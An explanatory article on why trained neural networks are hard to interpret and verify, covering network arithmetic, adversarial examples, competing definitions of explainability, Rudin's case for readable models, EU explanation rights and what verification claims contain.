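# Explaining and verifying neural networks: what it would take to check a learned model's reasoning

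## How a neural network computes and why its weights do not read as reasons

A neural network is a mathematical function, run as a computer program, that turns one list of numbers into another through many small arithmetic steps. The input might be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the output a score for each animal the photograph could show. People design the function's structure, and an automatic procedure called training sets the numbers that determine what it does. The language models behind chatbots are neural networks with billions of these numbers.

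Since no person chose those numbers, nobody wrote down a reason for any of them. Researchers try to make up for this in two ways. In interpretability research, often called explainability, they try to explain how a network arrives at its outputs. In verification research, they try to show that the outputs always have some stated property, for instance that a steering command stays within safe limits. Both start from the network's arithmetic, which is simple enough to do by hand.

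### Units, weights and layers

A neural network is built from units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products, adds another number called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation. The weights and bias are fixed once training is over, but the activation varies with the input.

A common choice for the last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Without the bend at zero, a hundred rounds of multiplying and adding would be equivalent to a single round, and the network could express only straight-line relations between input and output.

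Units that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, write a ReLU layer as max(0, Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, W is a table of weights with one row per unit, and b is the list of biases. In networks for images, the first layers might detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into patterns such as faces, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

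### A network with two units

Here is a complete network with two inputs, x1 and x2, two ReLU units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
y = h1 + h2

The first unit has weights 1 and −1, and the second has weights −1 and 1. The output adds the two activations with weights 1 and 1, and every bias is zero. For the inputs 5 and 2, h1 is ReLU(3) = 3 and h2 is ReLU(−3) = 0, so y = 3. For the inputs 2 and 7, h1 is ReLU(−5) = 0 and h2 is ReLU(5) = 5, so y = 5. In both cases y is the absolute difference of the two inputs, and a short proof shows that this holds for every pair.

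The full list of weights is 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1. A reader has to work out that these weights compute the distance between x1 and x2. Other lists give the same outputs. For example, doubling the two weights going into the first unit and halving the weight coming out of it leaves every output unchanged, because ReLU(2x1 − 2x2) is twice ReLU(x1 − x2). So a weight of 2 instead of 1 does not necessarily mean that an input has more effect on the output.

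### How training sets the weights

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, reduce a learning system to a short list: an architecture (the outline of the function), a set of example data, an objective that measures performance on those examples, and a rule for updating the weights. The objective is usually a loss, a number that falls as the outputs get closer to the right ones. The standard rule is

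θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

where θ(t) stands for all the weights after t steps and L for the loss. The gradient ∇L lists, for each weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight grows, and η is a small step size. Training starts from random weights and repeats the step many times.

Suppose the weight from h1 to the output of the two-unit network is still 0.8 where it should be 1. On the inputs 5 and 2 the network outputs 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, the correct answer is 3, and the squared error is 0.36. The slope of that error with respect to the weight is 2 × (2.4 − 3) × 3 = −3.6. With η = 0.01, one step of the rule raises the weight to 0.836, and the next output for the same inputs is about 2.51. Training on more examples moves the weight towards 1. The procedure uses only an error and a slope, and the concept of distance is not part of it.

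### Language models and the residual stream

A language model is a network that predicts the next piece of a text, and most current ones use a design called the transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer as a running sum. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream. Two types of layer then alternate. An attention layer moves information between tokens by computing how much each earlier token should count for the current one and bringing over a weighted mixture of their contents. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a layer of units like those above and works on each token's vector separately. Both types add their results to the vector rather than overwriting it,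 so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. A last table of weights turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

The stream may have tens of thousands of entries in a large model, and the individual entries have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one rotated the whole space of vectors and adjusted every table of weights to match, the model would behave exactly as before.

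### What written software has and a network lacks

A programmer who needed the function of the two-unit network might write this:

```
# Gap between the two altimeter readings, in metres.
# The autopilot hands over to the pilot if it exceeds 30.
def altimeter_gap(left, right):
    return abs(left - right)
```

The arithmetic is the same, but a reader can learn from the name and comments what the inputs are, what the result is for and which other part of the system depends on it. If the last line had a plus sign instead of a minus, a colleague could spot the mistake without running the program, because the line would contradict the stated purpose. Dividing a larger program into modules helps in a similar way, since each module has a job that someone can describe.

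Software companies build their routines around this. Google explains in its guide to software engineering that a second engineer must approve nearly every change and confirm that the code "does what the author claims it does". Google cares even more about whether other engineers can understand the change. Reviewers miss errors and comments go out of date, but reviewers can still check the code against the author's account of what it does.

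Ordinary software does something because a person programmed it to, whereas AI systems are "grown more than they are built", as Dario Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, borrowing the phrase from his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah. The closest thing in ordinary software is a compiled program, which has lost its names and comments, and Elhage and colleagues liken their work to turning such a program back into readable source code. The comparison somewhat understates the difficulty, because an engineer studying a compiled program knows that a person once wrote source code for it, but nobody knows in advance that a trained network's weights divide into parts that a person could name.

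### Why having every weight is not having a reason

Researchers can print every weight of a network they hold and record every activation, so the difficulty is not a lack of access. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) notes that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students understand those lines. Training then produces millions of weights, and even with all of them, Lillicrap and Kording could not say how the network tells a cat from a dog. An earlier neuroscience paper, *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015), observes that researchers know all of an artificial network's connections, the dynamics of every neuron, the learning rule and the whole training history, but still have to settle what understanding the network would consist of.

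Lillicrap and Kording attribute the difficulty to how little some networks can be compressed. Three rules are enough to never lose at tic-tac-toe, although the game can be played in 255,168 ways, but no one has found a short list of rules for playing Go well. Researchers who tried to shrink networks for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, could not easily get below about 100,000 parameters, and even the shrunken networks were unreadable. Lillicrap and Kording explain that most of what such a network contains comes from the world, which is full of arbitrary facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns tend to hold them. A short description cannot replace these facts because no principle generates them.

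This is a good argument against expecting a short and complete description of a capable network, but it has less force against narrower aims. Someone who wants to know whether the altimeter function can ever return a negative number does not need to know what an altimeter is, and someone who asks why a model refused one loan application does not need to know everything the model has learned about lending. Simon and colleagues accept the same facts but are more hopeful: "The central challenge is not *opacity*, but *complexity*." They expect mathematical regularities to emerge, as they did in physics. But the theory they foresee mainly concerns training and aggregate statistics, so even if it succeeded, it would not explain why a network gave one particular answer.

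Labeling a network's units one by one can be misleading, because many units respond to several unrelated things. Single units may also be the wrong thing to label. Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that most strongly activated a given unit and found that they had something in common, such as handwritten digits with a rounded lower stroke. But when they did the same for random mixtures of units, the groups of images looked just as coherent.

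### Adversarial inputs

Even when a network's reasons are hard to find, developers can still test its results. They routinely hold back a test set from the training data and measure how often the trained network is right on it. How much this shows depends on which inputs the test set contains. For example, if the second unit of the distance network is changed to ReLU(0.9x2 − x1), the network still gets a perfect score on pairs of positive numbers in which the first is larger, because the second unit outputs zero for all of them. But on the inputs 2 and 7, the changed network outputs 4.3 instead of 5.

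A more careful tester would include pairs of both kinds. That would not rule out the failures Szegedy and colleagues discovered, because they lie very close to inputs that the network handles correctly. An adversarial input is an ordinary input plus a small change chosen to make the output wrong. To find one, the researchers looked for the smallest change r to a picture x that would make the network assign x + r to a chosen wrong class, while keeping x + r a valid picture. Solving this exactly is hard, so they approximated it by numerical optimisation, adjusting the pixels while keeping the weights fixed. With AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, they altered correctly recognised photographs so that the network labelled them "ostrich", although people could hardly tell them from the originals.

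Their measurements on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, show that a network can do well on a test set and still fail on slightly altered versions of images it classifies correctly. One small network with two hidden layers of 100 units made no errors on its training images and 1.64% errors on the test set. Chosen distortions averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. Distortions made for one network also caused errors in another. The researchers trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the data. Distortions made for one of them, enlarged to 0.1, caused 43% errors in the other, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size.

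A chosen change to a network's input can affect its output much more than a random change of the same size. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes this to the largely linear behaviour of networks. For example, a single unit might have 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. Raising every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.05 and lowering every other pixel by 0.05 increases the weighted sum by 0.005 per pixel, or 3.92 in total. If the signs of the changes are random, their effects mostly cancel, and the sum typically moves by about 0.14. The advantage of choosing the signs grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

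The same square root appears in a recent theorem about whole networks. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) study convolutional networks, which are designed for images and apply the same weights at every position. Their networks have random weights and give a yes-or-no output determined by the sign of a number. For a typical input x with d entries, they prove that with probability at least 0.95 an adversarial input lies within a distance of order ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the length of the vector x. For an image of a million numbers, that distance is roughly a thousandth of ‖x‖, up to a constant factor.

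The proof first shows that, with high probability, the output at x is at most some constant a in magnitude, its slope there is at least C, and the slope changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Moving that far along the slope shifts the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. The theorem covers networks of fixed depth with smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and it assumes random weights, so it does not carry over directly to trained networks. It shows that the effect can arise without any flaw in the training data.

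Test sets miss these inputs because they sample what usually occurs. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial inputs might be extremely improbable and yet lie close to virtually every test case, much as rational numbers lie close to every number, though they said they did not know how often such inputs appear. More than a decade of work on defences has not removed the problem. *T-VSS* (2026), which proposes a new defence, describes vision-language models as still highly vulnerable and notes that existing remedies typically need labelled data and expensive retraining. The gap between test results and real-world behaviour is not limited to deliberate attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world.

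A network can therefore score well on a test while getting its answers in a way nobody would accept. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) raises this worry about today's most capable models. What would a person have to know about a trained network to say why it gave the answer it did? When would that knowledge be enough to guarantee how the network will behave on untried inputs?

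## What it means for a model to be explainable

Researchers call a model "explainable" or "interpretable" for several reasons, and a model can meet one standard while failing the others. A bank that describes its lending model as explainable might mean that a clerk could work out each decision by hand, or only that every applicant receives a reason they find satisfactory. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticized many papers for calling models interpretable without defining the word. He separated two questions that these papers treated as one: how the model works, and what else people can learn from it besides its prediction.

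### Models that a person can follow

Lipton's word for understanding how a model works is transparency, and he distinguishes three forms of it. A model from Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, is a good test case. It predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years:

```
if male and aged 18-20:                    predict arrest
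else if aged 21-23 with 2-3 past offences: predict arrest
else if more than 3 past offences:         predict arrest
else:                                      predict no arrest
```

*Simulatability* means that a person can take an input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. The rule list easily meets this standard. A 22-year-old with one past offence matches none of the first three lines, so the prediction is no arrest. The two-unit distance network also meets it, since a reader can compute its output by hand. Lipton does not call rule lists or decision trees interpretable as a class, because a very long one is harder to follow than a compact neural network. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, and one that asks 20 yes-or-no questions per case can have over a million endpoints. A person could follow a single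 case through it in a minute but could not take in the whole tree.

*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Another of Rudin's examples is a five-term points system that estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release. Being 18 to 24 at release adds one point, and a total of one point means a 50% risk, compared with 26.9% for zero points. A system with 10,000 such terms would still be decomposable, although nobody could simulate it. But a term that looks easy to read can mislead. Lipton notes that a model may link flu vaccination to higher or lower flu risk depending on whether its inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

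*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For linear models, which add up weighted inputs, mathematicians can prove that training arrives at a unique solution. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for deep networks in general. The rule list has this form of transparency as well. An algorithm called CORELS chose it by minimising

(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

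With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. CORELS found the provably best rule list for data from Broward County, Florida, in under a minute. The proof shows that no other list scores better on this formula, but it doesn't show whether the formula or the data are fair. The meaning of the term has since changed. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies it to models whose path from input to output can be inspected, which describes almost any network with published weights.

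Lipton contrasts all of this with post-hoc explanation, which people add after the fact to a model they may not understand. The explanation can be a written reason, a picture, a list of similar past cases, or a score for each part of the input, as in feature attribution. Developers can keep their most accurate model, but nothing guarantees that the explanation matches the model's calculation. In one system that Lipton describes, a first model chose actions in a game, and researchers trained a second to produce the kind of comments human players had made, so the comments could sound right however the first model chose its actions.

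### Opacity and three kinds of transparency

Philosophers of science faced a similar difficulty with computer simulations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements (roughly, those that matter for justifying the result). The process is essentially opaque if the person, given human limits, could never know them all.

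Under this definition, whether something is opaque depends on the person and the time. The weights of the two-unit network are opaque to someone until that person works out what they compute. Whether a large network is opaque depends on which of its elements count as relevant, which Humphreys says varies with the kind of process. If the relevant elements are the multiplications, a researcher can look up any one of them but could not go through them all. If they are the concepts and rules that the network has learned, researchers often do not know what those are. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, considers the definition too narrow and proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why its results arise.

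Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, divides the subject differently, by what a person knows about a program:

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out. For the altimeter example, this is knowing that it computes the absolute difference of two readings.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code or network brings that about. In the two-unit network, one unit handles the case where the left reading is higher and the other unit the opposite case.
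- Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data. On one flight, a sensor may have sent feet instead of metres.

Creel gives real cases of each kind of failure. Climate modellers add local fixes with no theoretical motive, until nobody can state the algorithm that the whole model follows. Cosmologists compared two standard software packages and found coding errors that users had missed. Cosmic rays flip bits in telescopes carried by balloons, and even a perfect understanding of the code would not reveal these errors.

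Creel also argues that following the steps is not enough. Checking a long program line by line could take more than a lifetime, and the checker might still not see how the steps combine. Lipton's simulatability seems to allow following just one input through a model, but the person may only have picked an easy path. A researcher can trace how every unit in a small image network responds to a photograph and still not know what rule the network has learned. In that case, the network lacks functional transparency.

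### How to judge an explanation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms. This excludes explanations meant for an algorithm to use. Doshi-Velez and Kim object that researchers mostly relied on recognizing a good explanation when they saw one, and they describe three ways to evaluate explanations.

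Application-grounded evaluation is the most demanding kind, because real users do the real task. Doctors might diagnose patients with and without the explanations while researchers count their errors. A good comparison is how much an explanation from another person helps. Human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task that ordinary people can do. They might choose the better of two explanations (forced choice), use an explanation to predict the model's output (forward simulation), or say what change to an input would produce a different output (counterfactual simulation). Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a stand-in for understanding, such as the number of rules in a list. This takes few resources, but it makes sense only if earlier studies with people have shown that the stand-in tracks understanding.

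An explanation that works well for people may still be false of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge assumes describes the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst kind, because it gives the judge no reason to doubt it.

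An unfaithful explanation can even improve people's decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want tests of faithfulness to exclude human judgement. People could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model only if they already understood the model.

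An explanation can reproduce a model's predictions without describing how the model reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg find a conflicting assumption in the literature, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under that assumption, any explanation that reproduces the predictions is faithful. But a program can compute the gap between two altimeter readings by subtracting one from the other and dropping any minus sign, or by first finding which reading is larger and subtracting the smaller from it, and the outputs are identical. In a more troubling example from Rudin, criminal history and age correlate with race in US data, so a rule that mentions race could closely match the predictions of a model that uses only history and age. Telling a defendant "the model expects you to reoffend because you are black" would then fit the outputs but misdescribe the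 calculation. Matching predictions is evidence of faithfulness, and it is much better evidence when the test cases include ones where the explanation and the model would disagree if the explanation were wrong, such as young white defendants with long records.

### An explanation that people like and cannot use

Suppose a bank attaches the same note to every loan decision, approval or refusal, that says "We weighed all of your circumstances with care and reached the decision that fits them best." Applicants find the note clear and courteous, and most prefer it to a page of figures. But people who are shown the note with a new application predict the model's decision no better than people who never saw the note. Definitions of explainability disagree about whether such a note explains the model's decisions.

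| Definition | Does the note satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Lipton: simulatability, decomposability, algorithmic transparency | No. The note reveals nothing about the model's calculations, parts or training. |
| Lipton: post-hoc explanation | Yes, as a type. He would still ask for evidence that it achieves a stated aim. |
| Humphreys: removing epistemic opacity | No. Applicants learn none of the relevant elements. |
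| Creel: functional, structural or run transparency | No, for all three. |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim: forced choice | Yes. |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim: forward or counterfactual simulation | No. |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim: functionally-grounded evaluation | Yes, if the stand-in is brevity. |
| Jacovi and Goldberg: plausible | Yes. |
| Jacovi and Goldberg: faithful | No. It gives no account of the model's reasoning that could be accurate. |

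Forced choice and forward simulation are both human-grounded tests, yet they give opposite results. A company that reports good results "in a study with users" therefore tells its customers very little unless it describes what the users did.

An explanation can fail a prediction test and still be faithful. A complete printout of a large network's weights, for example, matches the computation exactly, but no person could predict anything from it. The note has a different problem: no behaviour of the model would contradict it. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) requires any valid explanation of a network's mechanism to be falsifiable, so the note would not qualify. Someone could check the claim "We refused because your debts exceed half your income" by changing the debts, and later work on testing explanations by prediction builds on this idea.

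### Rudin's case for models that are readable by design

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain unreadable ones. A judge, she argues, has to combine a risk score with facts that are not in the database, and cannot do so without knowing what the score already includes. COMPAS, a commercial risk score widely used in US courts, does not include the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. COMPAS also needs more than 130 items of information. If the people who enter them get 1% wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake, and a defendant has little chance of spotting its effect on a score calculated with a secret formula.

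Rudin's next premise is that a separate explanation cannot fully match an unreadable model. If it did, she argues, it would be equal to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user may not know which cases those are. This argument is strong against explanations meant to reproduce a whole model, but weaker against narrower statements. For example, "the score never uses the applicant's postcode" could be exactly true of a model that nobody can read. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that explanations lose information, but they conclude that researchers should measure how faithful a method is on particular tasks or groups of inputs rather than expect perfection.

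A readable model, by contrast, is supposed to be its own explanation. This is plainly true of the three-rule list. It is less certain for the image classifiers that Rudin also recommends, which identify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as a sparrow's head or throat. The comparisons do determine the answer, but the network also learns what counts as similar. A user who sees two matching heads does not know whether the network matched them by colour, outline or something in the background. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs to be verified like any other. Researchers had treated the weightings that attention layers compute as built-in explanations until several studies cast doubt on them.

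The last premise is that readable models are often just as accurate. The three-rule list and COMPAS have similar rates of both kinds of error in Broward County, but this is limited evidence because COMPAS is secret rather than complicated. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin herself says it would probably be readable if the company published it. Better evidence comes from a 2018 credit-scoring contest that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Readable models performed no worse on the contest data, and one won a prize. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms were at most 1% apart on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from reading the results and correcting the data.

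Rudin also argues that accurate, readable models are likely to exist in many domains, because a finite dataset usually allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy. She calls this collection the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied it is, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. This does not guarantee that such a model exists for a given task or that anyone can find it.

That gap matters most for the tasks that made neural networks popular. Rudin's strongest claims concern tables of meaningful quantities, such as age or number of late payments. A photograph consists of pixels, and nobody knows of a short list of rules over pixels that recognises a tumour, or of a readable model that translates as well as a large language model. The researchers who tried to shrink image networks had met the same limit. Rudin accepts that some fields might need a complete black box, but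 says she has not yet encountered a high-stakes one. The objection weakens her general conclusion more than her policy proposals. One proposal would forbid a black box only where an equally accurate readable model exists, and a weaker one would require sellers to report how well readable models perform.

### Whether a good record can replace an explanation

Some philosophers argue that people do not need an explanation of a model if its record is good enough. The bioethicist Alex John London draws on medicine, where doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of why it works. Evidence that the drugs helped patients justified their use, and London would judge diagnostic models by the same standard. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defend a general version called computational reliabilism,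 which holds that people may trust the results of an opaque process if it produces correct results most of the time. Evidence of this reliability includes tests of the software, its past successes and failures, and expert judgement.

Doshi-Velez and Kim accept part of this. They see no need for explanations in postal sorting or aircraft collision avoidance, where mistakes matter little or engineers have studied the problem thoroughly in real use. They argue that explanations become useful when people cannot fully state what they want from the system or list the ways it might fail.

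Tests measure a model's reliability only on the cases tried. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The prediction was accurate because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, so fewer of them died. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would have received less of it and the prediction would have become false. Testing the model on more patients from the same records would only have confirmed its accuracy. Someone who could read the model might have noticed that asthma lowered the predicted risk.

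In the asthma case, a defender of reliability can fairly answer that the hospital should have tested the model in the role it was going to play, as drug trials do. But this does not help with inputs that no trial includes. *Verifiability as a Complement to AI Explainability* (Patil and Heinrichs, 2022) cites a network that read a stop sign as a speed limit of 45 because of a few small black and white rectangles on it. Patil and Heinrichs regard reliability as necessary but insufficient, and doubt that explanations will keep up with the most complex models. They suggest checking individual cases instead. A model that predicts a mental illness from a brain scan could also predict the patient's age and sex, which the doctor already knows. Errors in those predictions would give the doctor a reason to distrust the diagnosis, but correct predictions would offer only limited reassurance, since a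 network could recognise age well and still be mistaken about the illness. Patil and Heinrichs concede that choosing useful side predictions is hard.

### The legal right to an explanation

European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, but for years it was unclear what the explanation had to contain. In 2018 Rudin complained that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, did not settle whether an explanation had to be accurate or faithful to the model. A clearer answer came from a dispute in Austria, where a phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit standing as insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet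 had failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". A second court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the EU's highest court what the phrase required.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, that a company using automated credit assessment must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person assessed can understand which of their data it used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over an algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the company believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

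The words "actually applied" suggest that the explanation must be faithful to the model, and the person must also be able to understand it, so an explanation that only an engineer could follow would not qualify. The bank's courteous note would fail because it names no data. A printout of a network's weights would also fail. The three-rule list would pass with a sentence such as "you are 22 and have two past offences, and with one fewer the prediction would have been different". For a large network, the company would have to rely on a post-hoc explanation, and the summary gives no test for whether such an explanation matches the model.

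Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a second right, to a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A person has this right when an organisation bases a decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies to most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Article 86 can apply even when a human made the final decision, whereas the GDPR's rule on automated decisions concerns those based solely on automated processing. But Article 86 does not expressly require an explanation of how the model computed its output, so an organisation might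 comply without knowing much about the model's internal workings.

It is less clear when people can start using this right. The Act's general date of application, 2 August 2026, did not change when the EU amended the Act that summer, as the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte explains in *Digital Omnibus AI*. The amendment postponed the main high-risk rules in Chapter III, but Article 86 is not in that chapter, so on a literal reading it already applies. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A company could therefore argue that no system falls under Article 86 until then. In the meantime, someone refused credit by an automated system can still rely on the GDPR.

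## What it means for a model to be verified

"Verified" is as loose a word as "explainable". A company might call its model verified because a mathematician has proved something about every output it can give, or because it did well on a few thousand examples. To compare these claims, a reader needs to know what was checked, for which property, over which inputs, and how strong the evidence is.

### The four parts of a verification claim

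The object can be any of these:

- the input-output function, meaning all the answers the model would give, however it computes them
- the internal mechanism, as in the claim that a lending model never uses an applicant's postcode
- one output, such as a single program that a language model has written
- the fact that a given program ran, as when a company wants to prove that an answer came from the model it advertises

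The evidence may be a proof, a statistical bound, an estimate with no bound on its error, or a test on a limited number of cases. Here are three claims with all four parts filled in:

| | Digit classifier | Self-driving car | Phone network controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Input-output function | Behaviour of the whole car | Decisions, one at a time |
| Property | The label stays "7" | Fewer than three failures per million miles | Each user's traffic looks typical of its category |
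| Inputs | Every image within 0.01 per pixel of one picture | Journeys like those in the trial | 10,000 samples per controller, some of them synthetic |
| Evidence | Proof | Statistical bound, 95% confidence | Test |

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, and concludes that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This is weak evidence, because a car with a rate of exactly one per million would still complete a million miles without a failure about 37% of the time. With 95% confidence, the engineers could claim only a rate below about three per million. Even this bound no longer applies if conditions change, for instance if other drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them.

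*On AI Verification in Open RAN* (Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues, 2025) studies a phone network in which a trained controller divides radio capacity among three categories of traffic, including fast broadband and delay-sensitive messages, every 250 milliseconds. The researchers wanted a check quick enough to run alongside the controller, so they trained a decision tree to identify a user's traffic category from measurements of that user's traffic. The tree was right for 82% of the samples with one controller and 91% with another. They call the tree a verifier, and a mismatch could usefully alert an engineer. But the tree is also a learned model with a substantial error rate, and its accuracy does not show that the controller keeps delays within any limit.

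Computer scientists usually prove only narrow properties of neural networks. *Model checking* is a family of automatic methods that search all of a system's possible behaviours for a violation. According to the review *Model checking deep neural networks* (2025), researchers generally prove robustness (small changes to an input don't change the output), safety (some bad thing never happens) or consistency (similar inputs get similar outputs), rather than trying to prove that a network always gives the right answer.

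### Verification and validation

Verifying a system means checking it against its specification, while validating it means checking that the specification describes what people need. A proof that the altimeter function always returns the absolute difference of two readings verifies the function. Checking whether 30 metres is the right gap at which to hand control to the pilot is validation, and accident records are better evidence for that than any proof. Confusingly, machine-learning researchers use "validation set" for the data they hold back to tune a model, which is closer to verification by testing.

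In aviation, validating requirements means checking that they are correct and complete, and verifying a product means checking that it meets them. Engineers can trace each piece of ordinary software back to a requirement, but nobody can do this for a single weight in a neural network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore wants evidence about the learning process and the trained model, which it calls learning assurance. When EASA announced the second issue of its guidance, it listed learning assurance and explainability as separate concepts.

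The definitions are more settled than the rules. In a September conference paper, EASA (2026) called the third issue of the guidance "Proposed Issue 03". It also described NPA 2025-07, a draft set of detailed specifications that responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The trade publication Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

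Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, describe three definitions as central to learning assurance: a concept of operations, an operational domain, and an operational design domain for the learned component. The last sets out the component's operating conditions, so the developer must specify the set of inputs, which looser claims of verification often omit. But a developer would naturally describe the conditions in words, such as "paved runways in daylight", while the network receives pixels. No one has a formula that separates the pixel patterns of a paved runway in daylight from all others, so a proof about the network cannot cover exactly that set.

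### What people can and cannot specify

The digit classifier's property is easy to write formally. Let x be the picture, xᵢ the brightness of pixel i on a scale from 0 to 1, and sₖ the network's score for the digit k. The specification is

for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 0.01 for all i:  s₇(x′) > sₖ(x′) for every k other than 7

Every symbol in the formula stands for a number the network receives or produces, but the formula still depends on a human judgement that x shows a 7 and that changing each pixel by at most 0.01 could not turn it into anything else. At a tolerance of 0.5, the set of allowed images would include a plain grey one, which the network would have to call a 7. The same specification for a picture of a 1 would require it to call that grey image a 1, so no network could satisfy both.

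"This model reasons honestly" has no accepted formal statement. To write one, researchers would need to define what counts as a model's belief, find a way to read its beliefs from its activations, and specify which mismatches between belief and statement are dishonest. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same problem for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the world. A rule against advice the chatbot believes is harmful would again require extracting its beliefs, and people would still disagree about borderline cases of harm.

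A precise definition of a word like "safe" may not capture what people want from a system. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) define a system as safe if it never makes a false claim. They prove that a system that is safe in this sense and trusted (defined as the assumption that the system is safe) cannot also be an artificial general intelligence (defined as always matching or exceeding human ability). Their definition of safety is exact, but it concerns truth instead of honesty, so a model could violate it by sincerely repeating a textbook error or satisfy it while misleading people with carefully chosen true sentences.

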